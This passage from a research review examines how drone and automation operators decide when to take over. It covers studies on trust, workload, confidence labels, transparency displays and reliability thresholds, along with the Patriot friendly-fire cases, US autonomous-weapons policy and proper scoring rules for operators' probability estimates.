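The experiments on taking over mostly measured ratings of trust, ability or confidence, so they do not show how much stated probabilities explain the choice to take over. In the game with the 3-point charge, rated ability had a detectable but modest effect, and the match between the UAV's apparent intention and the participant's own preference often mattered more. The relative importance of these two factors could change in a task where taking over required skill.

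Workload can influence whether operators use automation even when their beliefs about it do not. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time on a simulator. The aviators did not supervise a UAV. They could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 90% reliable in half of the five-minute trials and 70% reliable in the other half.

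The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels, and their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how long they used it. The type of job made a large difference. They handed over resource management on their own initiative on 59 of 68 possible occasions and target tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt if they had rated their workload as high.

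The experiment had 17 participants and short trials, so it could have missed a moderate effect of trust, and the aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability. The aviators also had to switch the automation on, whereas a drone operator usually starts with it running. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can turn on and off, so the result may not carry over to takeovers.

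A busy operator who accepts help from imperfect automation may still be following the threshold rule, because a heavy workload makes taking over more burdensome. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also lists the risk of a decision and a person's manual ability as influences on reliance, separate from trust. A researcher who ignores these factors may mistake their effects for a failure to act on an estimate.

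Responsibility can also change how bad a failure is for the operator. Participants in the Chalmers experiment felt more responsible when the ground vehicle prompted them for a decision than in a separate mission where they could only watch, although they did not report a higher mental workload. The comparison cannot show whether feeling responsible changes people's choices, because participants had no choices to make in the watch-only mission. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which making people more accountable reduced automation bias, the habit of following automation instead of looking for information.

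Accountability could also discourage justified takeovers if operators expect more blame for their own mistakes than for the software's. The operator in the earlier example would succeed 90% of the time and has a threshold of 80%. If they count a failure at the controls as 100 points worse than a failure by the software, their 10% chance of failing makes taking over worth 10 points less on average, and their threshold falls to 70%. They would leave a drone alone even if they believed it had only a 75% chance of success. A researcher who knew their estimate but not their fear of blame would wrongly conclude that they had ignored the estimate.

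## What goes wrong when the estimate is wrong?

A wrong estimate can do harm before the operator has to decide whether to take over, because it affects how closely they watch the drone. An operator who thinks a drone almost never fails has little reason to check it, so they may notice a failure late or not at all. One who thinks it fails often will check it and take over too much, leaving less time for the other drones.

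### Checking too little and too much

Suppose a drone labels the objects it finds, and the operator can check any label. A check always reveals any mistake but takes attention worth 5 points, while an uncorrected mistake loses 100 points. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If the drone is right 92% of the time, the operator should check every label. An operator who believes it is right 99% of the time will check none, and will lose an average of 8 points per label instead of 5. If the drone is right 99% of the time but the operator believes the figure is 92%, they will use 5 points of attention on each label to avoid an average loss of 1 point.

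Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments on how people respond to automated alarms. The more often an aid's alarms were right, the more often people acted on them without checking. They also relied on the aid's silence more when it was more often right. A missed error therefore does not always mean that someone overestimated the aid. In Schuler's own research, participants had to detect threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted some loss of detection accuracy so that they could give more attention to tracking.

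An operator who underestimates a drone may take over needlessly, and the main harm is that they stop watching the other drones. Suppose each of four drones needs help about once every 20 minutes, at unpredictable times. If the operator spends three minutes flying one of them by hand, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the other three will need help in that time.

### An experiment with four UAVs

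In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) measured how well people caught software mistakes while supervising four simulated UAVs. They analysed results from 41 people, just over half of whom had no drone experience. The UAVs flew themselves along separate routes and photographed soldiers. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. They could correct labels and take extra pictures but could not fly the UAVs.

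Each participant completed four five-minute missions, which differed in who labelled the targets. The UAVs missed two targets in every mission. Whenever the software suggested or chose labels, it got two of 24 wrong.

| Who labelled the targets | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, without advice | 84.3% | 61 | 4 |
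| The participant, after a suggestion | 85.0% | 61 | 0 |
| The software, if the participant confirmed | 89.1% | 54 | 1 |
| The software, unless the participant changed the label | 88.5% | 53 | 2 |

Participants had significantly better identification and lower workload with the last two arrangements than with the first two. But they left the most wrong labels uncorrected, and found the fewest missed targets, when the software's labels stood unless participants changed them. There were too few wrong routes to rank the arrangements by that measure.

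Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent when they no longer had to confirm each label. The experiment can't show whether participants overestimated the software, because nobody asked for their estimates, but some evidence suggests they didn't. The experimenters had told them that the UAVs were about 90% reliable, close to the true figure of 92%, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements.

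A simpler explanation is how the display worked. When the software confirmed its own labels, the labelled targets went straight to a list of solved items, so participants had to look for mistakes themselves. In the other missions, participants had to deal with every target before it moved to that list.

The analysis may also have missed the people with the worst estimates. The researchers excluded six participants whose trust ratings, or the number of pictures they took themselves, were far from the average. These participants were the most likely to show extreme overtrust or distrust.

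Leaving the software alone was a reasonable strategy in this task. If the score covers all 26 targets on the routes, a participant who did nothing in the last arrangement would have scored 22 out of 26 (85%), about the same as the average when participants did all the labelling themselves. Participants who could change the software's labels improved its score by only about one target on average.

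### Losses from workload and the display

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) shows how much delay a poor display can cause. Five experienced military UAV operators monitored the condition of several simulated UAVs while the researchers improved the display in stages. At first, the operators compared each UAV's readings with a paper checklist and took an average of three minutes to notice that one had left its route. When the display alerted them to this, they took five seconds.

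A UAV flying at 15 metres per second covers 2.7 kilometres in three minutes and 75 metres in five seconds. With the first display, even an operator with a perfect estimate of the UAV's reliability would have intervened late. Practice is unlikely to explain why the delay later fell. The same five operators used every version and gained practice as they went, but the delay stayed at about three minutes through several earlier improvements and fell only when the researchers added the alert.

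With the better displays, one operator could monitor the condition of about 15 UAVs. Directing the UAVs' missions and cameras was much harder. The researchers asked ten operators to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three UAVs. Three completed the scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up.

In a later study, tools that automated some of the camera work let a single operator watch a building with three UAVs. Single operators missed 3% of the vehicles that left it, compared with 1% for a team of three. With four UAVs, single operators felt lost, and some watched three or fewer. An operator who ignores the fourth UAV is relying on it completely, whatever they think of its reliability, so any failures they miss would look the same as overtrust in a record of missed failures.

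Workload and the display can also produce what looks like disuse. Schuler describes a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. When alarms were often false and participants could not check them, they ignored many. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, although the alarms were no more accurate. In a further experiment, participants ignored more alarms when their other task was made more demanding.

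None of these experiments changed people's beliefs about the automation while keeping the display and workload the same. They measure what happens when people check too little or ignore good warnings, but not how much of the loss came from a wrong estimate.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Researchers often cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon for the claim that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, describes how the review reached that figure and tests it with a different method.

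Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies with several levels of reliability, a comparison could score 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, which rose with the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

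At 70% reliability, then, an aid made no difference on average across a particular set of tasks. That figure is the aids' actual reliability, not how reliable people believed them to be. According to Schuler, reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the scores.

Scores based on statistical significance also depend on how many people took part, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Rein and colleagues instead used the size of each effect, which is the difference in average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, nine of which were also in the earlier review. The fitted line was

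effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This line crosses zero at 65%, which is close to the earlier figure. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, so it is unclear whether an aid that is right half the time would help or harm. The crossover estimate also depends entirely on the only two of the 12 studies that found any negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

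The table shows some of the effects Rein and colleagues pooled. Positive numbers mean people did better with the aid, and an effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Simulated task | Reliability of the aid | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| UAV operation | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| UAV operation | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| Aircraft flight | 60% | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| Visual search | 67% | 2.89 and 3.23 |
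| Baggage screening | 78% | 0.61 to 2.46 |

An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people in a visual search task, but one that was right 80% of the time brought no measurable benefit in simulated UAV operation. People in the UAV simulation had several tasks at once, while those in the visual search had only one, which may explain part of the difference.

An aid's value, like the choice to take over, depends on how well people manage without it. Someone who is right 55% of the time will do better by deferring to an aid that is right 65% of the time, even though the aid's accuracy is below 70%.

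Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may continue to depend on an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better without its advice. Where that happens, part of the harm comes from misuse, because someone who knew when to ignore the aid would, in principle, be harmed only by its interruptions.

Two aids with the same reliability can make different kinds of error, and Wickens and Colcombe tested how this affects performance. In two experiments, student pilots did a tracking task while an alert that was right in 75% of encounters warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. The alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second. Pilots detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better in the second experiment. But in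 one of the flight studies that Rein and colleagues pooled, an aid prone to false alarms harmed performance more than one prone to misses, although both were 60% reliable.

An aid's reliability can depend on how researchers count the occasions when nothing happens. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. Its reliability was above their whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted the many pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored as successes, and below the whole interval when they did not. One aid in the pooled studies was 95% reliable overall but detected only 40% of the targets.

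The 70% figure is also hard to apply to many drones. In the studies that Wickens and Dixon included, people could see all the information that the aid used, and they knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes. A drone operator may have no independent view of what the sensors detect, or may believe that the drone never fails.

People can also get too little benefit from an aid that is right well over 70% of the time. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms at equal rates. Their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled for combining the aid's advice with their own judgement. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently. The researchers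 interpret the participants' inefficient use of the aid as strong disuse.

### Evidence from real operations

A documented case of misplaced reliance involves the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, rather than a UAV. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms.

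Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board described the system's operation as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement. The inquiries also identified problems with communications and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. A more accurate estimate of the system's reliability might have made the crews more cautious, but it would not have given them the missing information.

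Field evidence on highly autonomous drones is much less dramatic. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes 19 flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test sites in upstate New York. The drone stayed within the pilot's sight on 16 flights. On the other three, it flew out of sight and used a higher level of autonomy. Two certified pilots, aged 41 and 43, flew all 19 flights, and other qualified pilots rated their performance.

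On the more autonomous flights, the pilots scored about 5% lower for monitoring the drone's track and slightly higher for awareness of its altitude and surroundings. With only three such flights, these differences could easily be due to chance. The routes and winds also differed, and every flight was in good weather, so the pilots may have had little reason to intervene. The study reports no takeovers and did not measure how likely the pilots thought the drone was to succeed, so it can't show whether they intervened at the right times.

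Military research on handing over control is also at an early stage. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in a simulator of a crewed fighter jet. Average mission performance was 64% without assistance, 81% with a conventional autopilot and 89% when software recommended handing over control. Participants repeated the same mission and seem to have tried the three arrangements in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The published averages do not show how often participants accepted the recommendations, or whether they were right to do so.

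### What US policy requires of weapon operators

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also do so with appropriate care. The directive also calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as drones that only search for people or deliver medicine.

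The current version dates from 25 January 2023, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the same phrase about human judgement. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase without resolving its ambiguity. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, still treated the 2023 version as the US standard in an article written after September 2025. Another revision may follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* refers to a pending update and argues for tighter definitions.

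Whether an operator with a badly wrong estimate can exercise judgement depends on what judgement requires. Suppose an operator believes that target-recognition software is right 99% of the time, but in the present area it is right only 70% of the time. The operator has enough time to decide and can refuse any strike. They can exercise judgement if that only requires a real opportunity to decide, but not if it requires an informed decision, because they think the risk of hitting the wrong target is 1% when it is 30%.

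The training requirement supports the second reading, since operators would not need to understand a system's limits if the power to refuse were enough. But no operator's estimate is exact, and an error does little harm if it would not change the decision. Judgement about force also involves more than the software's reliability, so an operator who overestimates the software can still refuse a strike because civilians are too close.

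The source of the mistake matters too. An operator who has had good training and realistic testing can use their judgement well and still get the estimate wrong, for example because the enemy has just started using a new decoy. This is harder to say of operators whose training has discouraged them from doubting the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to decide and had learned to trust the classification.

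## Does showing the operator the odds help?

An operator who believes that target-recognition software is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, might make better decisions if the screen showed the odds. Researchers use the term "confidence information" for an automated system's displayed estimate of how likely its current advice is to be right. In the most direct test with uncrewed vehicles, this information changed people's individual decisions but did not improve their overall accuracy.

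### Confidence labels

Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft report the test in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). Each of 131 students completed 200 simulated missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose between two vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. The better choice depended on journey time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions. Students could accept or reject its advice but never controlled a vehicle. After each mission, the screen showed whether the advice and the student's decision had been right.

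67 of the students saw each recommendation labelled either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the software was right that often under each label. The other 64 students saw no labels.

The researchers measured the hit rate, which here means the share of right advice that people accepted, and the correct-rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that they rejected. They combined the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

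d′ = z(hit rate) − z(1 − correct-rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts wrong advice as often as right advice has a d′ of 0, while someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2.

Students with labels had a hit rate of 89%, a correct-rejection rate of 72% and a d′ of 1.98, compared with 88%, 73% and 1.99 without labels. The labels also made no significant overall difference to decision time, workload or trust, although the students who saw them did respond to them.

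| Label on the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | 10.3 seconds |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | 12.0 seconds |

The labels changed how readily students accepted advice but did not significantly change how well they could tell right advice from wrong, as measured by d′. In every 100 missions, 50 carried the "somewhat confident" label, and the software was right on 30 of those and wrong on 20. Compared with how they treated highly confident advice, students rejected about two more of the 20 wrong recommendations and about one more of the 30 right ones. Their extra caution therefore produced less than one more correct decision in those 50 missions, and they took longer over each decision.

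Even someone who used the labels perfectly could not have gained much. In the standard model behind d′, a person with a d′ of 2 who makes the best use of the advice is right on about 87% of missions if they know only that the aid is 75% reliable, and on about 89% if they also see the labels. Advice labelled "somewhat confident" is 60% likely to be right, which is still better than guessing between two vehicles. The label is therefore a reason to look harder at the mission, but not in itself a reason to choose the other vehicle.

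The same experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much the display showed of the automation's goals, reasons and expected results. In one block of 100 missions, students saw only how much weight the software gave to time, fuel and discoverability. In the other, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each, which conditions it had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for them. If the software had missed a rainstorm, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's calculation.

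The fuller display raised the hit rate from 86% to 91% and d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. It also shortened correct decisions by about a second and lowered workload. On these averages, students made about four more right decisions per 100 missions. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting right advice, since the correct-rejection rate rose only from 72% to 73%. The researchers found no sign that the fuller display and the confidence label were more useful together than apart, though they had expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to study the display more closely.

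### Why other studies found a benefit

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had better results with pilots. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a crewed-aircraft simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, continually updated. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

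The aid's accuracy differed much more between confidence levels in this study than in the mission task. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. With two possible answers, a pilot who always rejected the low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time, whereas someone who always rejected the "somewhat confident" advice in the mission task would be right only 40% of the time. The icing display could therefore change the best decision even for a pilot with no other evidence, which the labels in the mission task could not do. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the one recommendation in four that was right.

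Confidence information may also matter more when people are too busy to check everything. Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that people benefited from graded alarms, which might distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high" instead of giving a single warning. Participants in those experiments also had to do a second task without automation, while the students choosing vehicles had only one task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people under pressure rely more on such signals because they have less time to verify the advice.

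Suppose an operator receives ten recommendations, five of them 90% likely to be right and five 60%. On average, 2.5 of the ten will be wrong. Checking a recommendation always reveals whether it is wrong, but the operator has time to check only five. If the odds aren't shown, the operator will catch 1.25 mistakes on average. If they are shown, the operator can check the five 60% recommendations and catch two on average. With time to check all ten, the operator would catch every mistake either way.

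Changing how the odds are expressed seems unlikely to make confidence information useful where these conditions are missing. In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge, with help from an aid, whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. Participants could see the dots themselves, and the aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating of the evidence, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

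Newer tests outside aviation also had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first received an AI system's advice alone and then with an added feature. Those who saw the system's confidence became significantly better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, while those who got written explanations did not. Practice could account for some of the improvement, but it should have helped the other groups too. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found a pattern closer to the mission task. When the system displayed low confidence in a breast-cancer diagnosis task, people trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. Agreeing less is an improvement only when the advice is wrong, so this result alone does not show that people made better decisions.

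### A tool for weather risk

Displayed odds should help most when people can judge very little without them. Parmar and Thomas (2020) tested such a case in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, using the flight task with weather radar images mentioned earlier in connection with repeated risks. The 324 student participants did not fly the aircraft. On some trials, they judged whether a planned route would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous weather for the next 45 minutes. On others, they chose the safer of two routes. After each decision, they rated their confidence in it.

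One group saw only radar images, which were 15 minutes old. For the other three, the screen also gave the probability that the route would come too close to a storm at least once. The researchers generated these probabilities from the known outcomes, so that each group had a tool with a different Brier score. They then calculated how much each group's own score improved on that of the radar-only group:

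skill score = 1 − (group's Brier score / radar-only group's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect forecasts.

| Information on the screen | Tool's Brier score | Participants' Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | None | 0.24 | None |
| Radar and a tool as accurate as current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Radar and a moderately better tool | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
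| Radar and a much better tool | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The skill score of 0.41 is a substantial gain, but it came from a tool that Parmar and Thomas think would require considerable technological progress. With a tool as accurate as the forecasts available at the time, the gain was only 0.08.

The radar-only group scored barely better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The radar gave participants who had a tool little to check it against, and they would have done well to adopt its number. All three groups with a tool scored worse than the tool itself. They achieved roughly a third of the available improvement with the least accurate tool and half with the most accurate one. Parmar and Thomas suggest that telling people how accurate the tool is, or presenting the probabilities differently, might help them make fuller use of it.

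Real tools might be less useful than these scores imply. The researchers assigned the probabilities to routes regardless of what the storms looked like, so the tool was as likely to be wrong about an obvious storm as about a confusing one. A real forecasting model would probably be wrong more often about confusing storms, where a person most needs help.

The tool's format drew on earlier experiments. People understood repeated risks better when they read the chance that something would happen at least once than when they read the chance that it would never happen. They also made fewer mistakes with wind speed forecasts that used "90%" than with ones that used "9 out of 10", contrary to a common belief that frequencies are easier to understand. Parmar and Thomas did not compare formats, so their results show that people can use percentages but not whether another format would work better.

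### Which probability to show

A detector has several success rates, and some are much easier to act on than others. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared them in a simulated surveillance task with 60 university students. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a swarm of drones level while looking for a person in four photographs from the drones. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised someone. The photographs and the flight display were on separate screens, so checking an alert took attention away from flying.

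The researchers told participants about the detector's performance in one of three ways:

| Information | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Overall likelihood of success | How often is the detector right, whether it sounds an alert or stays silent? |
| Predictive values | If there is an alert, how likely is a threat? If there is none, how likely is it that the photographs are clear? |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | If there is a threat, how likely is an alert? If there is none, how likely is silence? |

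Participants who knew the predictive values or the overall likelihood relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Du and colleagues advise designers not to present these two rates directly. An operator who hears an alert wants to know how likely a threat is, and working that out from a hit rate requires the Bayesian calculation in the power-line example.

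Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper mostly fit this result. In a 2009 study, a device identified soldiers as "friendly" or "unknown", and telling people the chance that an "unknown" soldier was hostile improved their reliance on it. In a 2016 study, people supervising four UAVs adopted better strategies when they knew how often the target-recognition software was right. But a 2004 study found no evidence of a benefit from describing a monitoring aid's hit rate as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". A sonar display with rings showing the likelihood of a target also did not improve detection, even though that likelihood needs no further calculation.

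Predictive values change with the base rate, so a figure from tests over a town could mislead an operator over open country. The software has to recalculate the figure for each kind of mission.

An operator who knows the right probability still needs to consider the stakes before deciding what to do. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport alarm that is real 16% of the time, and suggest that an officer who ignored the consequences of a missed threat would need to check only 16 alarms in 100. But the officer can't know which 16 to check, so the choice is between checking every alarm and checking none. Which is better depends on how the harm from a missed threat compares with the attention each check takes.

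### Stating reliability in advance

A simpler method is to describe an aid's general reliability once, before the mission. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) did this in words, without giving a number, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In a similar vehicle-assignment task, 193 people completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers told the 65% group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and that errors might be relatively common, and the 90% group that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect.

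To score a hit, participants had to accept the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the aid's information was accurate. With medium transparency, people who had the less reliable aid had clearly lower hit rates than those with the more reliable one. When the display also showed how the aid had reached its scores, this difference was no longer significant. The added transparency seems to have kept people from disregarding good advice from an aid with a poor reputation.

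The fuller display did not prevent misuse. Among people who had it, those with the 65% aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the 90% aid rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the more reliable aid less closely. That is plausible, but the 90% aid made at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, so the difference is little more than one mission per person. In a wider test, transparency did not significantly change the effect of reliability on correct rejections.

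The descriptions always matched the aid's actual performance, and participants got feedback after every mission. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of experience.

Operators might pay more attention to the aid's reasons if they had to ask for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments, the first with an aid that was 80% reliable. People chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when the mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would lose them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than when the display was fixed.

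This time, the fuller display did not improve accuracy even when it was always present, although people decided faster with it. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled their group's experiments on the task and found that the fuller display improved accuracy overall. The evidence that transparency helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that confidence labels do, but a single experiment can easily fail to detect the benefit.

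### When a drone explains a mistake

In the vehicle-assignment experiments, people had time to study one recommendation, but an operator with several drones may have to follow several explanations at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people recorded missions of about 90 seconds in which four drones searched an area, with on-screen explanations of the drones' actions. For example, a drone might fly lower and slower because its software had detected mist. Participants could watch but not intervene. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience, who watched five each.

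In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. The online workers who saw this video correctly answered 23% of questions about the state of the mission, compared with 62.5% for workers who saw a drone correctly report mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But every video included some explanation, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have believed the false report without one. Poor evidence may also have led people to believe it. Most of the online workers who watched the video said they had looked at the drone's camera picture or wanted to, and the most common complaint about the video was that objects in it were hard to recognise.

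When two drones reported events at once, 64% of online workers understood both events with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones. Only about 16 workers on average watched each video, so the difference could be due to chance, but the workers' comments support it. Many said that too much was happening too fast. The short explanations, which described the event and the response beside the drone's symbol on the map, left them time to look elsewhere. When a drone reported a failure and a blinking symbol signalled an urgent need for manual control, six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

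An explanation can also make people more confident in a decision without improving it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which did not involve drones, people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Both accuracy figures were well below the 76% past accuracy that participants had been told the system had.

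Tests of explanations need to separate justified agreement with the AI from blind agreement. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does so in a simulated task where operators assess possible cyberattacks on drones. It records their decisions before and after they see the AI's output, so researchers can count how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice and how often they correct a wrong answer.

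### Design choices

For a takeover decision, the most useful number is the vehicle's chance of success if the operator leaves it alone, because the threshold rule is based on that chance. After the power-line alert, a display could show a 79% chance of completing the flight next to the operator's threshold of 80%. "Detector accuracy: 90%" would be true but could lead the operator to overestimate the danger. If the software can't estimate the chance of success, the next best number is the chance that the alert is real. Words such as "somewhat confident" need a percentage beside them, because people may interpret the words differently.

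Showing the operator a probability helps only if it is accurate. In the experimental design of *Learning to Trust* (2026), the best threshold for accepting an AI system's assessment is a displayed confidence of 0.5 if the signal is unbiased, but 0.75 if the system is overconfident. An operator who doesn't know about the overconfidence would accept too much advice. A later section covers how the machine can compute and update its confidence.

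The evidence favours drawing attention to the odds when they could change what the operator does and the operator can't check everything. If one of four drones has a 70% chance of success and the others have a 95% chance, an alert about that drone helps the operator decide where to look. A display that flickers between 93% and 96% would distract the operator. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's interface similarly gives a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence is below a set level. The weakness of this rule is that the operator gets no detailed explanation when the drone is confident but wrong. In one of their videos, a drone falsely reported mist with high confidence, and only two of the seven experts noticed the error.

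Designers could go further and let the software act alone when it is confident. In an experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. In the vehicle-assignment experiment, too, students were right about 88% of the time on missions labelled "highly confident", while accepting every recommendation would have raised that to 90% and saved about ten seconds per mission. But it would also have let through all the software's confident mistakes, including the 64% that students caught. Automating confident cases therefore suits choices where a mistake does little harm, such as which drone photographs a field, better than a decision to fly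 over a crowd.

People responsible for catching the software's mistakes need evidence that does not just repeat its conclusion. The fuller display in the vehicle-assignment task let students compare the software's calculation with the conditions on the map. Similarly, an alert about a suspected person on the ground should show the original camera picture beside it, large and sharp enough for the operator to recognise what is there. A box labelled "person" around a blurred shape only repeats the detector's conclusion. If the picture is too poor to tell, the display should offer a way to get a better one, such as sending the drone lower.

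## Can operators' estimates be improved by training, or corrected afterwards?

When the software has no reliable odds to display, operators rely on their own estimates to decide whether to take over. An employer can try to improve those estimates by training operators or paying them for accuracy. It can also adjust an operator's new estimates based on their past ones.

### Why payment by Brier score rewards honesty

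As the first section noted, operators can expect the best Brier score by stating the probability they believe. The proof weights the squared errors for success and failure by the believed chance of each, where *p* is the believed chance of success and *s* is the stated one:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = s² − 2ps + p = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (*s* − *p*)² depends on the stated number *s*, and it is zero only when *s* equals *p*. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper.

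An operator who believes the chance is 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 by stating 0.70, 0.25 by stating 0.50 and 0.30 by stating 1.00, where lower is better. If the employer instead paid according to the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, the operator would benefit from exaggerating, because the expected error would be 0.42 for stating 0.70 but only 0.30 for stating 1.00.

The Brier score penalises small departures from honesty very lightly. An operator who believes the probability is 0.70 but states 0.80 worsens their expected score by only 0.01, or one cent per flight if a perfect forecast earns a dollar. An operator who wants to look decisive might accept that loss.

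A prize for the most accurate operator removes even that penalty for exaggerating. Suppose two operators both believe a flight has a 70% chance of success, and the one with the lower squared error wins. If one states 0.70 and the other states a higher probability, the second wins whenever the flight succeeds, whether the higher number is 0.71 or 1.00. Paying operators for accuracy is also risky on real flights, because an operator who has predicted a failure earns more if the drone fails.

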